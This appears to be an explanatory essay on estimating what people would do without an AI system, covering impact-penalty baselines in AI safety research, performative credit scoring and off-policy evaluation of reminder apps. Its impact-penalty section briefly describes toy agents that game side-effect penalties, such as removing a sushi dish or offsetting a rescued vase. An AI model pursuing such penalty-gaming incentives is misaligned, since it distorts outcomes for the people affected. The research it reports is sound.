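# Estimating how people would behave without an AI from data collected while it is running

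## What a no-AI baseline is and when data can reveal it

A no-AI baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without an AI system. The system's impact is the gap between that estimate and what did happen. A bank needs a baseline if its credit scores alter who repays (a case of performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcome it predicts). So does a hospital that acts on a risk score, or an economist counting the jobs that chatbots have displaced. The baseline is hard to estimate from data collected while the system is running, because people have already followed its advice or adapted to others who did, and the data don't record what they would have done otherwise.

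Some AI safety researchers also want to include the baseline in the AI's objective, so that the AI scores worse the further it moves the world from where it would have been without the AI. They call the added term an impact penalty, or sometimes an impact measure. They have developed the idea mostly in theory and in toy environments, where the baseline doesn't have to be estimated from data. With real people it does, and the available data may not be enough to estimate it.

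### Impact penalties and their baselines

The motive for a penalty is that nobody can list in advance everything a powerful system should leave alone. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of a system told to filter the spam in one email account: shutting down the internet would satisfy the goal. Instead of adding prohibitions one by one, they have the system maximise

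U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures how much the system has changed the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. Because u has an upper bound and R does not, success at the task cannot make up for unlimited disruption.

A measure of change needs something to measure from. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat that as a separate design choice. At each time step their agent receives its task reward minus β·d(s, s′), where s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d is a measure of how far s deviates from s′, and β is a weight. They compare three candidates for s′:

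- The starting-state baseline is the world as it stood when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only.

"Doing nothing" means choosing the null action, such as sending no reminder or showing no recommendation.

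Only the starting state can be observed directly, and it is a poor baseline wherever other people are active. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a toy sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Measured from the starting state, an eaten dish is a change that the agent is penalised for, so the agent does better by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing. Victoria Krakovna, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika, wrote in a comment on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) that the baseline describes what happens by default, not necessarily what should happen, and is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause.

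The filter can err in two ways. If the baseline omits something people would have done anyway, the agent is penalized for their choices and gains by preventing them. If the baseline already includes something the agent caused, the agent is not penalized for it. In Vika's example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. The stepwise inaction baseline then treats the open door as part of the default, so the agent has no reason to close it, even if wind or a burglar could get in. An analyst who estimates normal behaviour from records of people who already use an AI makes the same mistake on a larger scale, because the AI's past influence becomes part of the standard for judging its present influence.

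The inaction baseline still counts the open door as a change, because the door stays shut in the world where the agent does nothing. But it has a flaw that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt, where it would otherwise be destroyed. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent does best if it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

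Researchers have not settled which baseline to use. Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise version, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it, on the grounds that it penalises each action once and inaction not at all. Krakovna later moved back towards inaction from the start, and said on the podcast AXRP that the choice of baseline remains an open question. She added that doing nothing is usually well defined in a toy world but much less so in the real one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash.

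Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a baseline to mark the border between helpful and harmful AI. Their "baseline value" is how good the course of events would be, by the designer's preferences, if no agent were deployed. They give that world its own rules for how one state leads to the next, separate from the rules for any action of the agent. In their toy grid, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 reflects the state of the world when the agent becomes available and 3.7 reflects improvements that people go on to make unaided. A comparison with the starting state would miss the 3.7. But they could calculate the 3.7 only because they assumed that the world moves a step closer to the people's goal with probability 0.8 at each time step. No designer has such a figure for real people, so Marklund and colleagues treat the no-agent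 rules as something the designer is uncertain about.

### The world given that the AI was never turned on

Armstrong and Levinstein define X as the event that a start signal reaches the AI and turns it on, and ¬X as the event that something blocks the signal and the AI stays off. Their baseline is the probability distribution over possible worlds given ¬X, and an AI has low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X. The event ¬X must have some chance of happening, because a probability conditional on an impossible event makes no sense. They suggest running the signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it.

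They compare probabilities rather than two particular histories, because any two histories diverge. Switching on a machine moves some particles, the weather is chaotic, and small differences compound. In their example, an election is extremely close, and the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins. Comparing the two histories would imply that the AI determined the government, but it had almost no effect on the chances anyone could have estimated beforehand, since many other small things could have decided such a close race. To use invented numbers, if Alice's chance was 50% with or without the AI, the AI's impact on the election is zero, whoever wins. If the AI ran a propaganda campaign that raised her chance to 95%, its impact would be 0.45.

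One of their proposed penalties makes this precise. They describe each possible world w by a list V_w of the values of millions or even billions of coarse variables, among them the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and set

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

which is the largest gap, over all combinations of values, between a combination's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off.

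Krakovna wants a baseline more specific than an average over possible outcomes. She gave the example on AXRP of a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the person comes, the agent should leave the dish for them to eat, and otherwise it should not destroy a dish that would have survived. An average does not distinguish the two cases. She provisionally suggested rerunning the baseline with the same random seed, which works in a simulator, but she did not claim to know how this would carry over to the real world.

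The noisy wire makes the baseline well defined but not known. Because the wire almost never fails, almost certainly nobody ever collects data from the world given ¬X, so the term P(V_w | ¬X) has to come from the AI's own estimates, as Armstrong and Levinstein intend. They concede in a footnote that if the wire did fail, people would probably just try again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises a related worry about asking a proposed system, Scientist AI, for predictions on the supposition that its own output influences nothing. If that supposition is inconsistent with the system's training data, any probability could appear valid.

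### Three meanings of "without the AI"

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI was never introduced to anyone. Vika treats an agent that does nothing as analogous to one that was never deployed. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. The distinction hardly matters for a robot and a vase, but it can matter a great deal for people. For example, drivers who know that a route-planning assistant is available may never learn the back roads, even if it is silent today.

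In the switched-off world, the AI arrived, changed people, and then stopped. If the assistant is turned off for a week, drivers that week still have whatever habits and gaps in knowledge it has given them. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to turn the assistant off now, but the wrong one for judging what it has done since its launch.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) distinguishes counterfactual from causal reasoning about an agent's impact. Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted is counterfactual, because the agent did act. Comparing futures in which it does or does not act from now on requires only causal reasoning. After launch, an experimenter can still switch the AI off and observe what happens, but nobody can create the world in which it was never deployed.

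One-person absence is the situation in which one person does not get the AI while everyone else still does. It can differ greatly from a world where the AI was never deployed, as in the case of traffic. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated Florence, Milan and Rome with 0% to 100% of drivers following a navigation service, in steps of ten percentage points. As adoption grew, traffic converged on fewer roads. In heavy traffic in Rome, the routes that Bing Maps recommended cut carbon emissions most when 20% of drivers followed them. At high adoption, they raised emissions to as much as 9.1% above the level with no adoption. If every driver in Rome but one followed the service, that driver would still sit in the traffic it created, so his journey would not show what driving in Rome would be like without the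 service.

A spillover is an effect of the AI on people who do not use it. (Statisticians often call this "interference", but work on impact penalties uses that word for meddling by an agent.) Cornacchia and colleagues acknowledge that their unguided vehicles share the roads with guided ones, which makes the differences between the two groups smaller than they should be. In a simulator, they can avoid this problem by running the whole city once with no vehicles guided and once with all of them guided, but a real city cannot be rerun this way.

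### What records can and cannot fix

Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each person, one with the AI and one without it. The AI's effect on that person is the difference between them, but only one of the two happens on any given occasion.

Suppose a route-planning assistant is on for all 1,000 drivers in a town, and records show that 600 of them take the bridge each morning. In one model, 300 drivers would have taken the bridge without the assistant, and the assistant added the other 300. In another, all 600 would have taken it anyway. Both models predict 600 drivers every morning, so another year of these records could not distinguish them. But an impact penalty equal to the number of cars the assistant adds to the bridge would be 300 under the first model and zero under the second.

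A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. The number of drivers who would take the bridge unaided is not identifiable from these records. Without assumptions, it could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so the assistant's effect lies somewhere between 400 fewer cars on the bridge and 600 more. Reporting such a range instead of a single value is called partial identification. If we assume the assistant never steers anyone away from the bridge, the unaided number is at most 600 and the range narrows to between 0 and 600 more cars, which still includes no effect.

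The records lack overlap, which requires some cases without the AI's action for every kind of person or situation. Suppose that one morning a fault leaves 50 drivers, picked at random, without directions, and 20 of them take the bridge. That 40% suggests that about 400 of the 1,000 would take it without directions. With only 50 drivers the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the true share could easily be 30% or 50%. More records now help, and after 5,000 such cases the error is below one point. The random pick also matters. If the fault had struck only drivers with old phones, the records would show how those drivers behave without directions, but not how the others would.

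The 400 may not apply to every no-AI world. The 50 drivers shared the road with 950 others who had directions. If the assistant had sent many of those others over the bridge, some of the 50 may have avoided it because it was crowded, and with nobody guided the number might have been 550. When there is spillover, a person has more than two potential outcomes, one for each pattern of who else has the AI. The 50 had also been using the assistant for months, so the fault showed how drivers used to the assistant behave on a morning when it fails for them and hardly anyone else. That is mostly one-person absence, with some features of the switched-off world, and behavior in the never-deployed world may differ considerably.

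Even if we knew for certain that 400 drivers would have used the bridge without the assistant, we would not know how many people it influenced. A rise from 400 to 600 could mean that 200 drivers switched to the bridge and nobody left it, or that all 400 left it and the other 600 drivers switched to it. So anywhere from 200 to 1,000 drivers changed their route. We can therefore calculate a penalty on bridge traffic exactly, but can only give a range for a penalty on the number of people whose behaviour changed. This gives Armstrong and Levinstein's preference for probabilities a practical advantage that they do not mention. A random fault or an experiment can reveal how behaviour is distributed without the AI, but working out what each particular person would have done, which is closer to what Krakovna is after, takes further assumptions.

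A Google study of Salt Lake City has a version of the bridge problem. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated the city's traffic on a day in December 2020 and estimated that navigation saved its users 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon emissions. The baseline was meant to represent drivers choosing their own routes, but the routes came from the location histories of people's phones, and some of those people may have been following a navigation app. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their estimates may therefore be too low. If every recorded driver had already followed the app's best route, the simulation would have shown savings near zero, however much time the app had really saved. They also compared simulated trip times with real ones and found a typical error of 17% off-peak and 25% at the peak.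 But the real times came from Google Maps navigation logs, so the comparison only tests the simulation for a city where Google Maps is in use.

Cornacchia and colleagues avoided that contamination by simulating unguided drivers, who take the simulator's fastest route with small random deviations to represent imperfect knowledge. The accuracy of this baseline depends on how realistically the simulated drivers choose routes. Before the deviations were added, the simulator's routes matched the navigation services' routes by 57% on average, while the services' routes matched each other by 76%. The effect the study attributes to navigation depends in part on that difference.

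### Where the missing information can come from

To say anything firmer about the unaided drivers, we need something beyond the record of 600 in 1,000, and there are few places to find it.

- Variation inside the logs. If the assistant sometimes took the null action, and the analyst knows the logging policy (the rule by which it chose its actions while the data were being recorded), those cases can stand in for the missing ones. Estimating from such logs how a different rule would have performed is called off-policy evaluation.
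- A learned model of how people choose, run with the AI's influence taken out. It will produce an answer whether or not the data support one.
- Outside shocks, such as an outage or a burst water main, that change the advice for reasons unrelated to where drivers wanted to go.
- Deliberate withholding. A holdout is a group chosen, usually at random, to go without the AI so that its outcomes can be observed. Random choice makes the group comparable with everyone else and does nothing to keep spillover out.
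- Data from before deployment, which come closest to a direct view of a world without the AI. They age, however. Krakovna remarked to AXRP that the world in which an agent never acted grows steadily more different from the actual one, and last year's traffic counts have the same weakness.
- Less-affected people, such as drivers in the next town or those who seldom open the app, on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in step.
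- Data from after a switch-off, which show people as the AI has left them.

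## A lender whose credit scores change who repays

A bank uses a model to predict which applicants will default, and it charges more interest to those with a high predicted risk. Some borrowers who could have kept up with smaller payments fall behind on the larger ones, and the bank records defaults that its own scores helped to cause. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses this lender as its running example. Refusing a loan can do similar harm. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) points out that an applicant who is turned down because the bank expects insolvency may go bankrupt for lack of the money.

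The no-AI baseline here is the default rate the bank would have had without scores.

### Stability without a baseline

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework of performative prediction in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the work that followed. The framework's central object is the distribution map, which takes a model's parameters θ and returns D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. For the bank, D(θ) describes the applicants and repayments it will see if it scores people with θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

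The bank doesn't know its distribution map, so it does what most companies do and retrains. It fits a model to recent loans, deploys it, collects new loans and fits again. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

In an invented example, all applicants are alike, the bank gives each the same score s, which is a predicted default rate, and the true default rate is 10% plus half of s. The bank starts with a score of 10% and sees 15% default. It raises the score to 15% and sees 17.5% default. The score keeps climbing towards 20%, where the prediction is right and the bank has no reason to change it.

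Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters, γ measures how sharply the loss curves in the parameters, and β measures how fast the loss's gradient changes with the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the invented case that factor is one half, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, then to 2.5.

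Suppose a second bank's borrowers default at a rate of 20% whatever their score. Once both banks' scores have settled, their latest records are identical, with a score of 20% and a default rate of 20%. Yet at a score of zero, 10% of the first bank's borrowers would default, compared with 20% of the second's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because data collected at a stable point never give the bank a reason to doubt its model. In general, those data also don't show how any other model would perform.

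The first bank's older records are more useful. In them, 15% of borrowers defaulted when the score was 10%, and 17.5% defaulted when it was 15%. A straight line through those two points gives the correct default rate of 10% at a score of zero. But this only works if the default rate changes linearly with the score and nothing else, such as unemployment, changed between rounds. The retraining procedure needs no such analysis, so a bank can reach stability even if it has kept only its latest batch of loans.

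An accurate model may still be changing who repays. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies prediction rules that shape outcomes and still give valid forecasts of them. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence regions for the stable point. These regions account for the way an error in one round's model alters the data for the next. In the paper's experiments, conventional regions missed the stable point far too often. The method estimates how the data respond to small perturbations of the deployed model, which does not require the whole distribution map. A bank could use it to estimate its stable model very precisely and still not know what would happen without a model.

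The basic distribution map also depends only on the current model, so it cannot distinguish the never-deployed world from the switched-off world. These worlds can differ, because a borrower who defaulted on a high-interest loan still has a damaged credit history after the bank abandons scoring. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) lets today's distribution depend on yesterday's as well as on the current model. It proves limits on how badly a model trained on a sample can do on the wider population, and these limits loosen as predictions change more people's behaviour. The paper illustrates this with German records on job seekers, where employment offices offer training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people the offices send on courses, the less reliably they can learn about the population.

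### The outcome at a chosen score

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues narrow the problem with a causal graph of three arrows. Features x affect the score ŷ, features affect the outcome y directly, and the score also affects the outcome. A borrower's debts raise her score and make default likelier by themselves, and the score makes it likelier still by raising her interest rate. The quantity they want is

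M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the expected outcome for someone with features x if we set her score to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, in which somebody overrides the model and assigns the score. A bank that knew M could evaluate a new model before deploying it by looking up M at the scores the new model would give.

The graph assumes that the model changes outcomes but not features, that it affects outcomes only through the score, and that one borrower's score does not affect another borrower. The first assumption is doubtful in lending. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that automated credit scoring can lead customers to alter their financial features to game the model.

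Even when the graph is right, a bank that kept features and outcomes but threw away the scores will mispredict what happens under a new model. Suppose the outcome is g(x) + αŷ, where α is the strength of the score's effect. Under the old model f_old, the best prediction from features alone is g(x) + α·f_old(x). After the bank switches to f_new, the truth becomes g(x) + α·f_new(x). The old prediction is off by α times the difference between the two scores, so under squared error the extra loss is

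α² · E[(f_new(x) − f_old(x))²]

For other well-behaved losses, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues bound the extra loss above and below by constant multiples of this expression. The expression is zero only if the score has no effect or the two models give everyone the same score. If α is 0.5 and the scores typically differ by 20 percentage points, the predicted default rates will typically be off by 10 points. More loans made under the old model will not reduce that error, and the bank cannot calculate it in advance because it doesn't know α.

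They propose recording the score with each borrower's features and outcome, then fitting a second model, a meta-model, that takes both the features and the score as inputs, which they call predicting from predictions. They found that benchmark datasets seldom include the predictions in use when the data were collected. A bank could recompute lost scores from a deterministic model if it had archived the model and its inputs, but it would have to log a randomised model's scores as it issued them.

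### Why one score per applicant is not enough

Recording the scores is necessary, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that it isn't sufficient when the score is a deterministic function of the features. Every applicant with features x received the score f(x), so the records contain nobody with the same features and a different score, which means overlap fails for every applicant.

The proof defines an alternative to the true M, h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)), which ignores the score ŷ and always uses the one the old model f would have given. In the bank's records the score always equals f(x), so h and M agree on all of them. But if scores affect outcomes at all, some new model would assign scores for which h and M differ. M is therefore not identifiable from these records.

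A linear case shows how much is at stake. Let x measure a borrower's debts and let Y be the number of payments she is expected to miss. Suppose the truth is Y = 2x + 0.5ŷ, and the bank's score is simply ŷ = x. The records then show Y = 2.5x, and these three accounts of how debts and scores contribute all fit them perfectly:

| Direct effect of debts | Effect of the score | Missed payments at x = 2, as recorded | Missed payments at x = 2, with the score set to zero |
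|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Any two numbers that add up to 2.5 would work equally well. If the bank assumes that neither debts nor high scores ever reduce missed payments, both numbers must lie between 0 and 2.5. The outcome at a score of zero could then be anywhere from 0 to 5 missed payments. This is partial identification, but the range is too wide to be of much use.

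If the score is x² + x instead, and the true effects are still 2 and 0.5, the records show 2x + 0.5(x² + x) = 2.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who assumes that debts have a straight-line effect a, and the score an effect b, needs a + b = 2.5 and b = 0.5 to match the records. The only solution is a = 2 and b = 0.5, which are the true effects.

This result depends on the assumption that debts have a straight-line direct effect. If that effect can be curved, debts alone could produce 2.5x + 0.5x², with no effect of the score. The records fit both explanations equally well, so the bank could not tell from them if its assumption was wrong.

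### Scores with noise, curves or steps

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three circumstances in which M can be recovered.

Randomising the score is the safest method, because it requires no assumption about the shape of the effects. If each applicant has some chance of receiving any score that the new model might give her, the records contain the comparisons the bank needs. Some systems already add noise to predictions to protect privacy. The bank can evaluate any new model if the noise can take any value, but only models with scores close to the current model's if the noise is confined to a narrow range. For a lender, though, random scores mean random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that regulatory requirements kept lenders from setting rates this way.

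Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning predictions at random before any model exists, while the organisation is still collecting its training data. Their aim is to detect whether predictions change outcomes, and for the simplest case they derive how many people each group needs:

N = 3.841 · [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Here a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions, and 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If a "low risk" label leads to 10% default and a "high risk" label to 20%, the formula gives about 98 borrowers per group. For 10% against 12% it gives about 1,880, and for 10% against 11% about 7,200. These figures are optimistic because the expected difference only just reaches significance at that size, so a test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect takes roughly twice as many borrowers. Gower-Winter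 and Krempl also assume that the effect is the same for all kinds of people. A bank that finds no difference in a few hundred loans therefore can't rule out an effect of one or two percentage points, which would matter across its whole loan book.

In the second circumstance, the one with x² + x, the score depends on the features in a more complicated way than the direct effect does. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a score overparameterised. Formally, no function in the class that the analyst assumes for the direct effect is proportional to the score. They also assume that the score's effect is proportional to the score and adds to the effect of the features. They find overparameterisation plausible because modern models are very flexible and there is no particular reason for debts to lead to default in a similar way to interest rates. But the bank trained its score to predict repayment.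 If the score is curved because default risk is curved, the direct effect has the same curve and the score is not overparameterised, a problem that is most likely when the score is very accurate.

The third is a score that comes in steps. Many lenders sort applicants into bands, so two people on either side of a boundary can have nearly identical finances and pay different rates. If the default rate jumps at the boundary, the analyst can attribute the jump to the band, provided nothing else changes abruptly there. The method fails if, for example, the bank also demands collateral below the same line. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it measures the effect for people near a boundary. Extending the estimate to everybody also requires assuming that moving up a band changes the outcome by the same amount for every borrower, but two extra percentage points of interest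 probably do more harm to someone with no savings than to someone with a year's income in the bank.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on 195,665 census records from California. They used real features, such as age, occupation and education, but simulated the outcomes by adding a score effect of known strength to an income formula. They then checked how well a meta-model trained under one score predicted outcomes under a very different one.

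When the score was a deterministic linear function of the features, including the recorded score made the predictions worse than leaving it out. The regression put all the weight on the score and none on the features. In the missed-payments example, that would be the split (0, 2.5), which implies that nobody misses a payment at a score of zero. The error was large no matter how weak the true effect was. When the researchers added random noise to the scores, gave the scoring model squared terms, or rounded its scores to four values, the meta-model did as well as one trained directly on data from the new score. A little noise was enough with a dataset this large, but with 5,000 records the error grew and became more erratic as the new score moved further from the old one.

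Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also ran a version with real loan-delinquency data, again with simulated score effects, in which the meta-model had the wrong functional form. It stayed accurate until the old and new scores were nearly unrelated. These results are encouraging for the statistical method, but the researchers generated the outcomes from their own causal graph, so the experiments could not test whether real borrowers respond as they assumed. They advise using such estimates for small, gradual changes to a model, and abolishing the score is rarely a small change.

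### When the bank has no score at all

So far "without the score" has meant a score of zero. But a score of zero is a confident forecast that the borrower will repay, so the bank would offer its lowest interest rate. A bank with no scoring model would do something else, perhaps charge everyone the same rate or leave the decision to a loan officer.

Suppose that without scores the bank would charge everyone 9%, and that it currently charges 9% to applicants with a score of 0.12. Then M(x, 0.12) gives the no-score outcome for every applicant, provided that scores matter only through the interest rate. If loan officers would set the rates instead, no single score works, because each officer would charge different people different rates.

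*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) uses separate equations for the outcome with and without the system. When the system is running, the outcome depends on the features and the prediction. When it isn't, the outcome depends on the features through a different function, and nothing in the model links the two functions. The paper proves that records collected while the system is running do not, on their own, identify average outcomes without it. Randomising the predictions would not change this, because it would only give more information about the first function.

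They suggest a way across that does not involve turning the system off. The bank asks the loan officer what rate she would offer before she sees the score, writes down her answer, and then shows her the score so that she can proceed as usual. If scores affect repayment only through the rate, then

E[Y | x, no score] = sum over rates r of P(officer would offer r | x) · E[Y | x, r]

The first factor comes from the officers' recorded intentions, and the second from ordinary loans made with the score. In an invented example, officers without the score would offer one kind of applicant 8% interest in 70% of cases and 12% in the rest. If 5% of these borrowers default at the lower rate and 9% at the higher, the default rate without the score is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 9% = 6.2%. If officers using the score give 80% of the same applicants the higher rate, the actual default rate is 8.2%, so using the score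 raises defaults by two percentage points.

This requires the bank to have made loans to similar people at every rate the officers would choose, and to have recorded anything else that influenced both the rate and the risk, such as an impression from the interview. At best, it estimates what would happen if the scores were switched off, rather than if they had never existed, because the officers are already used to having them. An officer may also try less hard when she knows the score is coming.

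Some systems can refer a case to a person, which looks equivalent to having no system. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, call this a neutral prediction and state the assumption that the human then acts as if there were no model. Their running example is a radiologist, but a loan officer might well read a referral as a warning sign. A trial that randomly assigns the system to branches can refute the assumption. The analyst compares applicants whom the system refers with those in the other branches whom it would have referred. A difference in their average outcomes shows that a referral is not equivalent to having no system, but equal averages do not prove equivalence, because individual differences may cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also derive bounds on the effect of an untried model, but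 those bounds assume that predictions leave the true label unchanged. That is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for a lender predicting default.

A borrower's score can also affect whether her neighbours repay. If high interest rates push several households on a street into default, house prices may fall and their neighbours may struggle to refinance. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues model each person's outcome as depending on her own score with strength α and on her neighbours' average score with strength β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, lowering one borrower's score by one unit changes her outcome by 0.5, while lowering everyone's by one unit changes it by 0.8. Where neighbours have the same scores, a meta-model fitted to the bank's records can estimate the full 0.8, because each borrower's own score equals her neighbours' average. Randomising scores borrower by borrower best isolates the effect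 of a single score, but it breaks that link, so the trial would find 0.5 and miss the other 0.3.

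## A reminder assistant whose logs hold few cases without a reminder

The lender scored every applicant, so its records had no cases without a score. But a reminder system has the option of sending nothing, so its log can include what people did without a reminder.

Suppose an assistant reminds people to take their medicine and logs 1 for each dose taken and 0 for each dose missed. The designer wants a no-AI baseline, the share of doses people would take if the assistant never sent anything. In off-policy evaluation, "never send anything" is the policy being evaluated, and the data come from the logging policy, the assistant's ordinary behavior, which sends reminders for some doses and not for others.

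### Weighting the silent cases

If the assistant is silent more often in some situations than in others, the average outcome when it was silent can be a poor estimate of how people would behave without it. Suppose the log covers 1,000 doses, 500 in the morning and 500 in the evening. The assistant skips half of the morning reminders but only one in ten of the evening ones. Without a reminder, people take 80% of morning doses and 40% of evening doses. The log then has 250 morning doses without a reminder, of which 200 were taken, and 50 evening doses without one, of which 20 were taken. The average over these 300 doses is 73%, but if nobody got a reminder the rate would be 60%. The estimate is too high because evening doses are half of all doses but only a sixth of those without a reminder.

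Importance weighting corrects this by counting each logged case according to how much likelier the new policy would have made it:

V = (1/n) · sum over i of [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ

Here xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ the action, rᵢ the outcome, μ the probability the logging policy gave that action, and π the probability the new policy would give it. Under "never send", π is 1 for silence and 0 for a reminder. Cases with a reminder therefore get weight 0, and each silent case gets weight 1/μ. The weight is 2 for a silent morning and 10 for a silent evening, so the estimate is (200 × 2 + 20 × 10)/1,000 = 0.6, which is correct.

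Each log entry needs to record the situation, the action, the outcome and the probability of that action at the time, as Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) set out in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. An app that writes an entry only when it sends a reminder leaves out the cases without one, which matter most for estimating how people would behave without the AI.

The probability also has to be the right one for the situation. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of an app that prompted inactive adults to walk. At each of five moments a day, the app sent nothing with probability 0.4. But it always sent nothing if sensors suggested that the person was driving, walking or running, or had just finished a bout of activity, or if the person had turned the notifications off for a few hours.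 Those moments should count once, because the app was certain to send nothing, whereas moments when the random draw led to no prompt should count 2.5 times (1/0.4). An analyst who used 2.5 throughout would give the moments when the app could not send a prompt too much influence on the estimate.

### Ten silences in a row

A designer usually wants to know what months without reminders would do, and for that the weight has to cover a person's whole history. If each history has H steps, the estimate becomes

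V = (1/n) · sum over i of [product over t = 1 to H of π(aᵢₜ | xᵢₜ) / μ(aᵢₜ | xᵢₜ)] · (rᵢ₁ + … + rᵢH)

Under "never send", any history that contains a reminder gets a weight of zero. If the assistant is silent half the time, a person goes ten steps without a reminder with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A log of 100,000 people would have about 98 such histories, each weighted to represent 1,024 people. If the assistant is silent one time in ten, the probability is 1 in 10 billion, so a log of everyone alive would contain, on average, less than one such history.

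A survey by Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, gives the general rule. If the ratios at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution, the average squared weight over H steps is the one-step average raised to the power H. For "never send", the one-step average is 1/p, where p is the chance of silence, so the ten-step average is 1,024 if p is 0.5 and 10 billion if p is 0.1. The estimate's variance grows roughly in proportion to the average squared weight.

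Weighting each day's outcome only by the actions up to that day gives limited help. The estimate for day three can then use everyone who went the first three days without a reminder, or one person in eight, but the estimate for day ten still depends on the one in 1,024 who went all ten days without one. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error of this method can grow as 2 to the power H, where H is the number of decisions. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that, over a finite horizon, the method does not always have lower variance than weighting by the whole sequence of actions.

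Qian and colleagues describe a trial with nearly the same numbers as the invented case. BariFit, an app for people who had had weight-loss surgery, sent a morning text reminding them to record their food, with probability 0.5 on each of 120 days. A participant had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting no such text on the first ten mornings, and about a 1 in 10³⁶ chance of getting none over all 120 days. Even that participant would have received BariFit's other messages, which included daily step goals and suggestions to move about. Qian and colleagues note that an estimate for one part of an app holds only alongside the parts that everybody gets.

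The scarcity comes from randomizing again at every step. For two other features of BariFit, including whether people got occasional days off from step goals, the researchers randomized once per person, because they wanted to compare strategies kept up for four months. If the reminder designer did the same and left 1% of new users without reminders from the start, each of those users would count as 100 people in the estimate on both day 10 and day 300. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats the logging probabilities as something to choose with the later estimate in mind. But the designer has to choose them before launch, and most logs come from systems whose designers had other goals.

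### What a single silence measures

When histories are long, people who run notification systems often weight only the current step. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this and accepts some bias in return for low variance. That is reasonable for comparing two similar sending rules. It is a problem for estimating "never send", because one-step weighting doesn't remove the effect of the assistant's past reminders on people, and that effect is what the designer wants to know.

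Suppose people took 70% of their doses before the assistant existed and take 85% with it. After a year, some have stopped keeping track themselves, and people take only 50% of their doses on a day without a reminder. One-step weighting then gives 50% for "never send", so the reminders appear to add 35 points, although the gain over never deploying the assistant is 15. If the year of reminders had built a habit instead, people might take 80% on a day without one, and the reminders would appear to add only 5 points. The designer could not tell which of these had happened from such data, however much was collected.

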